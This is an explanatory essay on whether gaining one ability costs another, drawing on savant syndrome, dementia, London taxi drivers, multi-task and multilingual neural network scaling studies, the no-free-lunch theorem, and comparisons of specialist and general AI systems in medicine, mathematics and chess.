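Francesca Happé and Pedro Vital proposed in 2009 that people who take less interest in the social world have more time and mental resources for a talent. This budget tradeoff would predict that autistic savants have weaker social skills than other autistic people. Hughes, Ward and colleagues tested this in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (2018), using questionnaires to compare 44 autistic adults who reported a skill beyond the general population's with 36 who didn't. The two groups reported about equal social and communication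 difficulties. The savants were more sensitive to sights and sounds, more interested in how systems work, and more obsessive about getting things "just right".

Hughes and colleagues also taught calendar calculation to 13 autistic savants who didn't already have the skill, ten other autistic people and 35 people without autism. After about 35 minutes of training, the savants got 74% of the questions right, the other autistic people 58% and the people without autism 77%, but these differences could be due to chance. On the harder questions, the savants took about 18 seconds to answer and both other groups about 12. Hughes and colleagues think the savants were checking their answers, and that savant skills grow out of obsessive practice. The savants may instead have found the task harder, although the groups were equally good at mental arithmetic.

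In Daniel and Menashe's much larger sample, the children with savant skills had an average IQ of 96, compared with 76 for the others, and their social difficulties were slightly milder. If savant skills reduced general ability, the children who had them would more likely have the lower average IQ. But this comparison is between different children, so there could still be a tradeoff within each child.

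The best-known case of a tradeoff within one person is Nadia, an autistic girl who made remarkably realistic drawings from the age of three but hardly spoke. The psychologist Lorna Selfe reported that Nadia's language improved at school while her drawing gradually became ordinary. For a time, she drew in both the realistic and the ordinary style, sometimes on the same sheet of paper. Treffert considers Nadia an exception, since in his experience training a savant's talent improves language and daily living skills without any loss of the talent. Meilleur and colleagues found that on average about 12% of people lost a given type of skill, but they didn't establish that learning something else caused the loss.

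### Skills that appear after brain damage

Some people develop savant skills only after an injury or illness. In the 1990s, the neurologist Bruce Miller and colleagues began describing patients whose artistic or musical skills emerged during frontotemporal dementia, a group of diseases that gradually destroy the front and sides of the brain. Treffert counts 12 such patients in Miller's reports.

In *Prevalence, Timing, and Network Localization of Emergent Visual Creativity in Frontotemporal Dementia* (2023), Friedberg, Miller and colleagues estimated how often this happens. They searched the records of 689 patients and found 17 (2.5%) with new or changed visual creativity. According to a talk published by the patient organisation AFTD (2023), eight of the 17 were new to art, seven had shown some interest before, and two were already artists.

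Published case reports, by contrast, make new artistic activity look common in frontotemporal degeneration. *Frontal lobe neurology and the creative mind* collects 34 cases, and in 16 of them the patient took up art for the first time. But doctors are much more likely to write up patients who start painting than those who don't.

Friedberg and colleagues suggest that the disease damages areas that normally suppress part of the visual cortex. If they are right, one part of a healthy brain holds back another, which is the kind of conflict between abilities that Hoel describes. But nearly all patients suffer the damage without gaining artistic ability, so most of the losses are not part of a tradeoff. The art also has gaps. UCSF (2023) reports that it rarely focused on faces and that, when it did, the expressions were often bizarre.

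New art also doesn't always mean a new ability. *Beauty in the shadow of neurodegenerative disease* describes patients who paint for hours and compulsively repeat the same composition. Anyone who starts painting for hours a day gets a lot of practice. *Creativity in frontotemporal dementia* (Souza, Volle and colleagues, 2009) compared 17 patients with 17 healthy people, and the full paper, *Poor creativity in frontotemporal dementia* (2010), reports that the patients did much worse on a standard creativity test.

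Allan Snyder, an Australian neuroscientist, argued that everyone has savant skills but that higher-level thinking normally blocks access to them. To test this, he and his colleagues used magnetic pulses to briefly reduce activity in the left frontotemporal area of healthy people. In their 2003 experiment, four of 11 men changed their drawing style, and some of them also got better at proofreading. Robyn Young and colleagues tried a similar method in 2004 and found that five of 17 people improved at tasks such as drawing, memory and calendar calculation. In 2006, Snyder's group reported that ten of 12 people got better at guessing how many dots had flashed on a screen.

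These experiments tested only 40 people in total. When each person does several tasks, a few people will improve on something by chance or through practice. The researchers also looked mainly for gains, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the same pulses made other abilities worse.

### London taxi drivers

A cost is easier to measure in healthy people who learn a difficult skill as adults. To get a licence, London taxi drivers have to memorise about 25,000 streets and thousands of landmarks, which usually takes three or four years. In *London taxi drivers and bus drivers* (2006), Eleanor Maguire, Katherine Woollett and Hugo Spiers compared 18 of them with 17 bus drivers, who spend as much time in traffic but follow fixed routes. The taxi drivers knew the city better, but they were worse at redrawing a complicated line drawing from memory half an hour after copying it.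 They also had more grey matter at the back of the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation, and less at the front.

Woollett and Maguire followed 79 trainee taxi drivers and 31 other people for several years to check whether people with poor memory for drawings were more likely to become taxi drivers. Their 2011 paper, *Acquiring "the Knowledge" of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, reports that the groups performed alike on memory tests at the start. By the end, the 39 trainees who had qualified had more grey matter at the back of the hippocampus than before. They were better than the comparison group at judging distances between London landmarks, but worse at redrawing a figure from memory.

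This is good evidence of a tradeoff between abilities, because the researchers tested the same people before and after training. The trainees were not a random sample, though, and those who qualified may have differed from the rest in ways that the first tests did not detect. The most likely cause is that a huge mental map of London takes up some of the hippocampus's limited capacity for storing new spatial information, which would make this a budget tradeoff. Preliminary results from a small number of retired drivers suggest that the effect may partly reverse when people stop using the map.

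The loss is also narrow. In a separate 2009 study, Woollett and Maguire found that taxi drivers were worse at learning new associations, such as which object belonged in which place, but their working memory, perception and recognition of individual items were normal.

### Exceptional memories

In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon trained a student known as S.F., who had an average memory, to repeat lists of random digits. His span rose from seven digits to 79 after about 230 hours of practice over a year and a half.

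S.F. was a keen runner and turned groups of digits into running times. He remembered 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, nearly a record for the mile. He then combined these groups into larger ones. The method didn't work for letters, and his span for consonants was only about six.

The training made S.F.'s memory more uneven without making any part of it measurably worse. It took 230 hours that he could have spent on letters or something else. That is a budget tradeoff too, but a person with more hours could learn both.

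Some people have an exceptional memory without such training. People with highly superior autobiographical memory can recall what they did on most days of their adult lives and which day of the week each date was. Aurora LePort and colleagues tested 11 of them in 2012. They remembered personal and public events far better than a comparison group, but scored about the same on most standard laboratory memory tests. They also had more obsessive traits, which may lead them to go over their memories often. In 2013, Lawrence Patihis and colleagues found that 20 people with this ability were as prone to false memories as anyone else. Their skill is narrow, but these results don't show that it makes them worse at anything.

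### Savants without an impairment

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a 2017 reply to Hoel, argues that savants are evidence against his position. If the nature of thinking forced every gain to come with a loss, it would be hard to explain why some savants function very well overall. The essay instead attributes the losses to the way human brains happen to be built. Damage or unusual development occasionally leads to a better arrangement that evolution had not found, but far more often it breaks something, because there are many more ways to harm a brain than to improve it. The essay adds that mental abilities correlate positively in most people.

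Treffert reports acquired savants with no apparent loss, including one whose skill appeared after a lightning strike. But doctors rarely have thorough test results from before such an accident, and a small loss is easy to miss. A taxi driver would also seem unimpaired unless someone tested their memory for new drawings or associations. Savants without losses may also be overrepresented in case reports, as dementia patients who become artists are.

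Even if a savant had certainly lost no other ability, there could still be a tradeoff at the limit of what a brain can do. The savant could be like mind C in the earlier example, which had unused memory and could improve its vocabulary without getting worse at arithmetic. Cases of skill gained without loss are a stronger objection to Hoel's claim that adapting a brain to one problem handicaps it at another. S.F. spent 230 hours training his memory for digits, and his span for letters stayed ordinary.

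## When learning one task harms another

Trainee taxi drivers who memorised London's streets got worse at redrawing a figure from memory. Researchers can study such losses more closely in artificial neural networks, because they can train one network on a single task and an identical network on that task plus another. If the second network does worse on the shared task, the extra task has caused negative transfer. Often the second network does better instead, because the two tasks have something in common.

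### Conflicting steps in a shared network

A neural network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes them in many small steps, each chosen to reduce the network's errors as fast as possible. When one network learns two tasks with the same parameters, a change that helps with one may harm the other. Researchers call this gradient conflict, after the gradient, the mathematical term for the direction of fastest change.

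Suppose a network has only two parameters. The step that reduces errors on task 1 fastest is (1, 0), which raises the first parameter and leaves the second unchanged. For task 2, the fastest step is (−2, 1). The simplest way to train on both tasks is to add the two steps, which gives (−1, 1). This lowers the first parameter instead of raising it, so the network gets worse at task 1.

To find how much a small step helps with a task, multiply it by the task's own best step, entry by entry, and add the results:

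| Step | Gain on task 1 | Gain on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), best for task 1 | 1 | −2 |
| (−2, 1), best for task 2 | −2 | 5 |
| (−1, 1), the sum | −1 | 3 |
| (1, 3) | 1 | 1 |

The step (1, 3) improves both tasks, so the loss on task 1 came from how the program combined the steps. Some step always improves both tasks unless their best steps point in exactly opposite directions, as (1, 0) and (−2, 0) do, or one task has no direction left in which to improve. A network on the Pareto frontier has to be in one of these two situations. In any other situation, gradient conflict slows learning but doesn't force a choice between the two abilities.

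Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) write in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* that interfering gradients are only one possible cause of negative transfer. The tasks may also need to be learned at different rates, or one may dominate the training. Other researchers have designed rules for weighting tasks differently. One rule provably leads to a Pareto-optimal network, but when Standley and colleagues tried it, it put too little weight on one task and did worse overall than adding the task losses without weights.

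### Which vision tasks help each other

Standley and colleagues measured how five vision tasks affect one another, using about four million images of the insides of buildings. The tasks were to label the objects in a scene (segmentation), estimate distances, work out which way each surface faces, find distinctive points and find edges. The researchers trained a network on every possible combination of tasks. They then compared each two-task network with two half-size networks that had learned one task each, so that both sides used the same amount of computation. Each of the ten pairs gives two results, one per task:

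| Change from learning a second task | Smaller network (4 million parameters) | Larger network (16.5 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 results | −1.2% | +13.5% |
| Median of all 20 results | +1.4% | +1.5% |
| Results that got worse | 9 | 8 |
| Edges, learned with segmentation | −34.6% | +27.8% |
| Surface directions, average over partners | −4.8% | −4.1% |

The average effect of learning one task on another went from harmful in the smaller network to helpful in the larger one, mostly because of a few very large gains in finding edges and distinctive points. The median hardly changed, and almost as many results got worse in the larger network as in the smaller one.

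One task can also help another without being helped in return. Learning to judge which way surfaces face improved performance on the other task in 15 of 16 networks, across four versions of the experiment. But learning another task usually made the network worse at judging surfaces.

Which pairs of tasks conflict depends on the network as well as the tasks. The pattern of help and harm in the smaller network barely correlated with the pattern in the larger one (0.08), and similar tasks didn't reliably help each other. A conflict between two tasks in one network is therefore weak evidence that they would conflict in another.

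### Capacity measured in bits

*Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence* (Turner, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of task conflict that makes few assumptions about how a mind works. In this theory, a mind's capacity is the number of bits of information it can keep about its situation when it chooses an action. One bit is enough to distinguish two equally likely possibilities.

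A simple example is an agent on a line of squares. If both rewards are to its right, it can collect them by always moving right, so it doesn't need any information about its situation. If there is one reward on each side, it has to switch direction at some point, and it needs one bit of information to choose which way to go. With less than one bit, it can get better at reaching one side only by getting worse at reaching the other.

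The general theory uses a function from information theory called the distortion-rate function:

D(R) = the smallest average value of KL(π\*, π) that is possible when I(S; S̃) ≤ R

Here S is the agent's true situation, and S̃ is the simplified version the agent keeps in mind. I(S; S̃) is the number of bits that S̃ carries about S, and R is the agent's capacity in bits. π\* is the best possible choice of actions, and π is the agent's actual choice. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the bandit problems, measures how far apart these two choices are. So D(R) is the smallest gap between the agent's behaviour and the best behaviour that is possible with R bits, when the agent simplifies the world as well as it can.

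Suppose a reward is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and an agent sees which side it is on. With one bit of memory, the agent can remember the side and always go to the correct one, so D(1) = 0. With no memory, it has to behave the same way in both cases. It comes closest to the best behaviour by going left half the time and right half the time, which gives D(0) = 1.

Turner and colleagues define a task's complexity as the smallest capacity at which D(R) reaches zero. The example has a complexity of one bit. An agent with at least that much capacity can do equally well on both sides, so this is a budget tradeoff, which disappears when the agent has enough capacity.

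They also prove a limit on how much reward a lack of capacity can cost:

lost reward ≤ √D(R) / (√2 · (1 − γ)²)

Each reward is at most 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number below 1. The limit is loose. If γ is 0.9, no agent can earn more than 10 in total, so the formula is informative only when D(R) is below 0.02.

To see what an agent does when it lacks capacity, Turner and colleagues simulated one on a grid of nine squares. It started in the centre, and a goal appeared in one of two known places around the edge. The agent specialised only when one goal was more rewarding. If one goal was next to the centre and the other in a corner, it favoured the nearer one, especially if that goal also appeared more often. When the two goals were equally near and equally common, it hedged, going towards each half the time. With goals in opposite corners, the most complex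 case, it moved almost at random.

Agents didn't always do worse on more complex tasks. An agent with very little capacity did worse with goals on opposite edges than with goals in neighbouring corners, although the corner problem is more complex. Reaching neighbouring corners takes some of the same moves, so a crude plan still works for both.

The hedging depends partly on how the theory measures mistakes. It uses a divergence that becomes infinite if an agent never takes an action that the best policy sometimes takes, so an agent that minimises it never gives up on a goal completely. If the reward is on the right 70% of the time, an agent with no bits minimises the divergence by going right 70% of the time, and it finds the reward 58% of the time. An agent that maximised reward would specialise more, always going right and finding the reward 70% of the time.

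The theory also leaves out pairs of goals that no mind could achieve together, however large its capacity. It explains how a shortage of capacity causes tradeoffs, but it can't show that every tradeoff has that cause.

### More languages in one model

Language models offer a larger test, because developers can keep a model's size fixed while adding languages. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) did this in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, with models that learned between 7 and 100 languages. Going from 7 to 15 improved the results, particularly for languages with little available text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Adding more then made the model worse at every language. Average accuracy on a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. Conneau and colleagues called this the "curse of multilinguality".

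They then made the models wider as they added languages. A wider model with 30 languages matched the original with 7, but an even wider one with 100 did worse than the original. They attribute the remaining gap to the vocabulary, which stayed at 150,000 words and word parts even though it had to cover many more languages.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the effect much more precisely, using 774 training runs and models of up to 8 billion parameters. They fitted this formula to a model's average error in each language:

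error = floor + A · K^0.11 / N^α + B · K^(−0.04) / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of text in each language. The other letters are constants. Quadrupling the number of languages raises the second term by about 16%, because the languages have to share the model's parameters. But it lowers the third term by about 5%, because the model learns something about each language from the others.

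To add languages without making a model worse at the original ones, a developer has to increase both the size of the model and the total amount of training text. For four times as many languages, the model has to be 1.4 times as large and the total text 2.74 times as long, which is about 32% less text per language. Training then takes 3.8 times as much computation. Training four separate models of the original kind would take four times as much, so sharing one model still uses slightly less computation despite the conflict between languages.

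Longpre and colleagues also estimated how much each of 38 languages helps or harms each of the others when a model learns the two in equal parts. A score of zero means the second language makes no difference. The average was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts, so most languages interfered with each other at least slightly. Closely related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other. The scores of badly matched pairs were closer to zero in larger models, but longer training hardly changed them.

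### Text, images and sound in one model

Different kinds of data can compete in the same way as languages. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, trained more than 250 models on text, speech, images, code and descriptions of molecules. They compared models trained on two kinds of data with pairs of models trained on one kind each. In their formula, a model trained on both kinds gains a fixed amount from what the two have in common and loses an amount that shrinks as the model and its training data grow. They call the point where the gain equals the loss the "competition barrier".

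For speech and text, Aghajanyan and colleagues predicted that reaching the barrier would take the least compute with a model of about 28 billion parameters trained on 45 billion tokens. They then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it outperformed models trained only on speech or only on text. This is a counterexample to Hoel's claim that adapting a network to one problem handicaps it at another. It is only one pair, but the formula predicts the same outcome for any two kinds of data that share something useful, because it treats the gain as fixed and the loss as shrinking.

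More recent results are less favourable to mixing types of data. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) ran 268 experiments with text, images and audio, using models with up to 8.3 billion parameters. Text and images interfered with each other, and images interfered even more with audio. Audio had almost no effect on text or images.

Learning more text made the model better at describing images but worse at generating them, so "image ability" is too coarse a label here.

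### Forgetting after further training

So far the networks have learned their tasks at the same time. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on different data to teach it something new. In the example with two parameters, training on task 2 alone repeats the step (−2, 1), which harms task 1 twice as much as the combined step did. The program no longer measures errors on task 1, so it doesn't correct them. Researchers have known since the 1980s that networks can lose old skills this way, and they call the most severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

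Khandelwal and colleagues measured forgetting in an 8.3-billion-parameter model that had learned only text. They trained it on another 50 billion tokens in two mixtures. When 80% of the new data was text, the model's errors on text stayed close to what their formula predicted. When only 20% was text and the rest was images and audio, the errors on text rose sharply and didn't settle. The formula accounts for how much of each kind of data a model has seen but not the order, and the 20% mixture was the only result in the test where it clearly failed.

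In a smaller experiment, whether a network forgot a skill depended on the order of its training examples. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, trained small networks on pictures and recordings of digits. One task was to add a pictured digit to a spoken one and give the last digit of the sum, which a network can learn only from examples that contain both. When all these examples came first, the network learned to add but had forgotten how by the end of training. When they spread the same examples evenly through training, the network kept the skill. It therefore had enough capacity for this skill along with the others, so a lack of capacity can't explain the forgetting.

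Mixing old data into the new training prevents much of this forgetting but uses up training time. Only a fifth of the new training went to images and audio in the mixture that protected Khandelwal and colleagues' model.

Forgetting is also hard to predict. Longpre and colleagues took models that had learned 420 languages and trained them further on one language at a time. Errors in another language sometimes rose immediately, and sometimes fell before they rose. The earlier training could also eventually limit performance in the new language. Models with 2 billion parameters that started from the multilingual version were ahead at first, but models trained only on the new language overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Longpre and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

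### Learning quickly and doing two tasks at once

Even when two tasks help each other during learning, a mind may be unable to do both at once. Musslick and Cohen (2021) argue in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* that this limit is a drawback of learning quickly.

One example is a network that is shown coloured words and can already read a word aloud or name its colour aloud. It now has to learn to point in a direction that depends on the word. The quickest way is to connect the part that already recognises words to the part that controls the hand. But if the network then has to name a colour and point at the same time, recognising the word also activates the habit of reading it aloud, which interferes with naming the colour. The network could avoid this by building a second word-recognising part just for pointing, but that takes longer to learn.

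Sharing parts between two tasks therefore makes learning faster, while using separate parts lets a person do both tasks at once. Musslick and Cohen suggest that people usually start with shared parts and use attention to do one task at a time. With enough practice at doing both together, the brain can separate the parts each task uses. The conflict affects when a person can use each ability, and someone who does the tasks one after the other may be excellent at both.

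Making a network larger does not necessarily let it do more tasks at once. In *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2020) count two tasks as conflicting if they share an input or an output, or if a third task connects the input of one to the output of the other. Suppose a network has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, and has learned a task for every pairing of an input with an output. Any two of its 10,000 tasks then conflict, so it can do only one at a time. A network ten times as large with the same design could also do only one. If each input were connected only to its own output, the first network could do 100 tasks at once, but those would be the only tasks it knew.

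Real networks fall between these extremes. Petri and colleagues prove that the maximum number of tasks a network can perform at once grows in proportion to its size, while the number expected under realistic conditions grows much more slowly. They also trained 400 small networks on up to 30 tasks each, and accuracy dropped at about the number of simultaneous tasks the theory predicted.

### What remains in larger models

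Khandelwal and colleagues' formula separates two ways in which mixing data can do harm, and model size affects them differently. The first is that different types of data compete for parameters. If 10% of the training data is text, the model performs on text as if it had 66% of its parameters. At the same 10% share, the figure is 47% for images and 19% for audio. This competition matters less as the model grows, because even a fifth of a very large model is enough.

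The second is that other data can make each example less useful. In an even mixture of text and images, the model learns about as much from its text as it would from training on 24% less text alone. The formula gives the same figure for a model of any size, so a larger model wouldn't make up for the loss, but about 32% more of both kinds of data would. This part of negative transfer is also a budget tradeoff, but the missing resource is data or training time.

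It is less certain that the second part stays constant as models grow. Khandelwal and colleagues fitted one number to models of all sizes, which assumes it does. Longpre and colleagues found that interference between languages shrank in larger models, but their score doesn't separate the two kinds of harm.

None of these formulas could reveal a permanent conflict, because none allows other tasks to raise the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The formulas fit well, which is some evidence that any permanent conflict is small for the data researchers have tried. But the largest model in these experiments had 30 billion parameters, and a small conflict would be hard to see while a shortage of parameters or data still causes most of the error.

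Forgetting doesn't fit into either part, because it depends on the order of training. Adding parameters may reduce it, but the model that lost skill with text had 8.3 billion parameters, and the remedy that worked was to keep training on text.

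## Specialist against generalist systems

Training a network on extra tasks can make it worse at the first one, which suggests that a system built for a single job should beat one that does many. Hoel named this principle after the no-free-lunch theorem, which other writers cite as evidence that no system can be truly general.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered programs that look for the best of many options by trying them one at a time. A problem f gives every option a value, and the program learns a value only by trying that option. Let P(d | f, m, a) be the probability that program a gets the list of results d from its first m different tries on problem f. Then for any two programs a₁ and a₂,

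sum of P(d | f, m, a₁) over all f = sum of P(d | f, m, a₂) over all f

Across all possible problems, any given list of results turns up equally often whichever program does the searching. If one program beats another on some problems, it must lose by the same total amount on the rest. A program that looks for high ground by walking uphill does no better on average than one that walks downhill.

This happens because the theorem gives every possible problem equal weight. Among the problems that fit the results so far, each possible value of an untried option occurs equally often. Past results therefore don't help in choosing which option to try next.

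David Wolpert had earlier proved a similar theorem about learning from examples, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate with oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose someone has tasted six kinds, found them all bad, and has to predict whether the other two are good. There are four possibilities:

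| Truth about the two untasted kinds | Right if predicting "both bad" | Right if predicting "both good" | Right if predicting "first bad, second good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bad | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| First bad, second good | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First good, second bad | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both good | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |

Predicting that a pattern will continue works no better here than predicting that it will reverse. Each method is also the best in at least one row, so none dominates another.

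### Why real problems are different

The averages are 50% only because all four rows count equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that weighting the rows equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since the six bad bowls then provide no evidence about the other two. If there is instead a 70% chance that both are bad and a 10% chance of each of the other three possibilities, predicting "both bad" is right 80% of the time on average, while predicting "both good" is right only 20% of the time.

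Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that when all problems in a set are equally likely, the search theorem holds exactly when shuffling the values among the options in any problem always produces another problem in the set. Maps of real landscapes don't meet this condition. Shuffling the heights of every square metre of Switzerland would leave no mountains or valleys, and walking uphill would be useless as a search method. Igel and Toussaint report that very few possible sets of problems meet the condition, and that the kinds of problem people want to solve are unlikely to.

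Wolpert (2020) says in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the theorems were never meant to suggest that all problems are equally likely, but that rejecting this assumption doesn't justify any particular program. A program does well only if it suits the problems it is given. If the 70% chance had been that both untasted kinds were good, for example, the person who expected the opposite of past experience would have done best.

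*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that one program can suit many real problems because real data tend to follow simple patterns. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. A very short program can output a million alternating yeses and noes, but a million coin flips almost certainly need a program about as long as the list itself. Fewer than one in a million of all possible yes-or-no lists of a given length can be shortened by even 21 bits, but real datasets can usually be shortened a lot.

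To test whether neural networks share this preference for simple patterns, Goldblum and colleagues turned each row of data tables, on subjects such as airline delays, into a picture with one pixel per column. They then trained a small image-recognition network on the pictures. The network predicted well, even though the pictures had none of the shapes and edges that such networks are designed to find.

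Goldblum and colleagues also combined a small network that does well with few training images and a large one that does well with many. They added a penalty for relying on the large network, and the combination worked well in both situations. This is evidence against the idea that every problem needs its own kind of learner. Still, doing well on many problems is easier than matching the best specialist on each.

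### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagreed publicly about whether even people have general intelligence. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory. The Decoder reported the exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*.

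Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means doing well in every environment a computer could simulate, which is what Legg and Hutter's measure rewards. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. He calls a system general if its design is "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory", and he thinks human brains and large AI models come close to this.

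Hassabis's and LeCun's positions are more compatible than they sound. A person with enough paper could run a chess program by hand and play its moves. If the program needs a billion steps per move and the person does one step a second, each move takes about 32 years. This person is general in Hassabis's sense but terrible at chess in LeCun's. However, Hassabis's definition assumes unlimited time and memory, so it can't be used to determine whether a real mind has to give up some of one ability to gain another.

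LeCun also doesn't share Kelly's doubts about what machines will be able to do. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains.

### The argument from finite energy

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues made a longer case for specialisation in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026). They argue that no system could be good at every computable task. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, then restate the point in terms of energy. A system that spends a finite amount of energy learning a few tasks will do better at them than one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because each task's share then approaches zero.

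The energy argument may be right, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. Wolpert and Macready count only how many different options a program tries. They leave out running time and other computing resources, so their result would also hold for a program with unlimited energy.

The theorem doesn't favour specialists either. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates it with a graph of how well different classifiers do on every possible problem. The area under the curve is the same for each classifier, including a general-purpose one.

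Without the theorem, the energy argument describes a budget tradeoff, and its strength depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 100 units of training: 80 for skills that all ten require, such as reading, and 20 for the task itself. Ten specialists need 1,000 units in total, while one generalist can reach the same level on every task with 80 + 10 × 20 = 280. But a developer who has 280 units and cares about only one task would probably get a better system for it by using them all on that task.

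Because energy is finite, a specialist has an advantage over a generalist with the same budget. In practice, the specialist's budget is often smaller, because a general model can earn money from many more users.

Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that tasks can help each other when they share structure, but they expect competition between tasks to matter too. They predict that a system that both models protein folding and folds laundry won't match a specialist at modelling proteins, unless it has specialised parts. This exception matters for Kelly's argument because a single system with one part for proteins and another for laundry could still be excellent at both.

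Their own goal for AI is also very broad. They want systems that can learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and they would measure progress by how fast a system learns. If such a system could keep everything it learned, it would eventually outperform every human at all of those tasks.

### Specialists that general models overtook

General models overtook several specialist systems within about a year. Google made Med-PaLM 2 by training its general model PaLM 2 further on medical questions. Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind combined AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, with the geometry program AlphaGeometry 2.

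| Test | Specialist | General model | How long the specialist led |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | Med-PaLM 2: 86.5% (May 2023) | GPT-4 with special prompts: 90.2% (November 2023) | 6 months |
| ConvFinQA (questions about financial reports) | BloombergGPT: 43% (March 2023) | GPT-4: 76% (2023) | Never, since GPT-4 came out two weeks earlier |
| Mathematical Olympiad | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2: 28 of 42 points (July 2024) | Gemini Deep Think and an OpenAI model: 35 of 42 points each (July 2025) | 1 year |

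To get the medical result, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft showed GPT-4 similar questions with worked answers and had it answer each new question five times, with the options in a different order each time. This raised the cost per question but didn't require any medical training of the model.

In the olympiad, the specialist system, AlphaProof, was slower than the general models. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof then took up to three days on some of them. A year later, the general models read the problems in English and finished within the contestants' limit of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. One of them, Deep Think, had some special preparation, since Google DeepMind had given it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems. AlphaProof still had the advantage that a computer could check its proofs, while human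 graders had to read the English ones.

General models have since solved much harder mathematics problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which also writes code and fills in tax forms, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark that includes research-level problems.

These results count against Hoel's claim that specialists always win, but they don't test the energy argument. GPT-4 was a different model from the ones behind Med-PaLM 2 and BloombergGPT, and probably had a much larger training budget than BloombergGPT. A fairer test compares a specialist with the general model it came from.

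In 2024, Daniel Jeong and colleagues compared a range of openly available medical models with the general models they were built from. When each model was given three example questions first, the medical version was significantly better in about 12% of comparisons and significantly worse in about 38%, with no clear difference in the rest. Extra medical training can therefore fail to help, perhaps because the general model had already learned most of what the extra text contained.

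### Chess engines and language models

Specialists still win easily at chess. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen of Princeton introduce Queen, a system that plays chess and gives reasons for its moves. Queen combines a small language model with a neural network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026) adds the Princeton team's ratings for the two parts on their own:

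| Player | Chess rating |
|---|---|
| The engine's network alone | 2987 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| Queen's language model alone | 514 |

At these ratings, the engine's network would score about 99 points in 100 games against Gemini 3.1 Pro, counting a draw as half a point. The strongest engines are even better because they also search ahead. *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026), a report on a personal website, lists the engine Stockfish at 3653, although that rating comes from a different list.

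Ratings for language models vary a lot from test to test. A leaderboard listed in *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at only 1869 in April. The gap between specialist systems and language models is so large that this uncertainty doesn't affect which is ahead.

The engine also needs far less computation. LeCun notes that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. The blog post *LLMs and path autonomy* describes two games between GPT-5.5 and a Claude model in which the moves that used the most tokens took about 25,000 each, almost as many as GPT-5.6 Sol writes for a whole task on Artificial Analysis' index at max effort. GPT-5.5 ran out of its allowance during the second game, fell back to random moves and lost.

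A small network can play chess very well if it does nothing else. *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* reports that a Google DeepMind network with 270 million parameters reached a rating of 2895 without searching ahead. The largest version of GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, had about 650 times as many parameters.

The gap between general models and good human players is smaller on chess puzzles. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) is a benchmark of 100 newly generated positions in which Stockfish finds only one best move. The best general model solved fewer than 40% of them when the benchmark came out in December 2025. Five human players, most rated between 1700 and 2400, solved between 40% and 75% of a slightly harder sample, taking a few minutes per puzzle.

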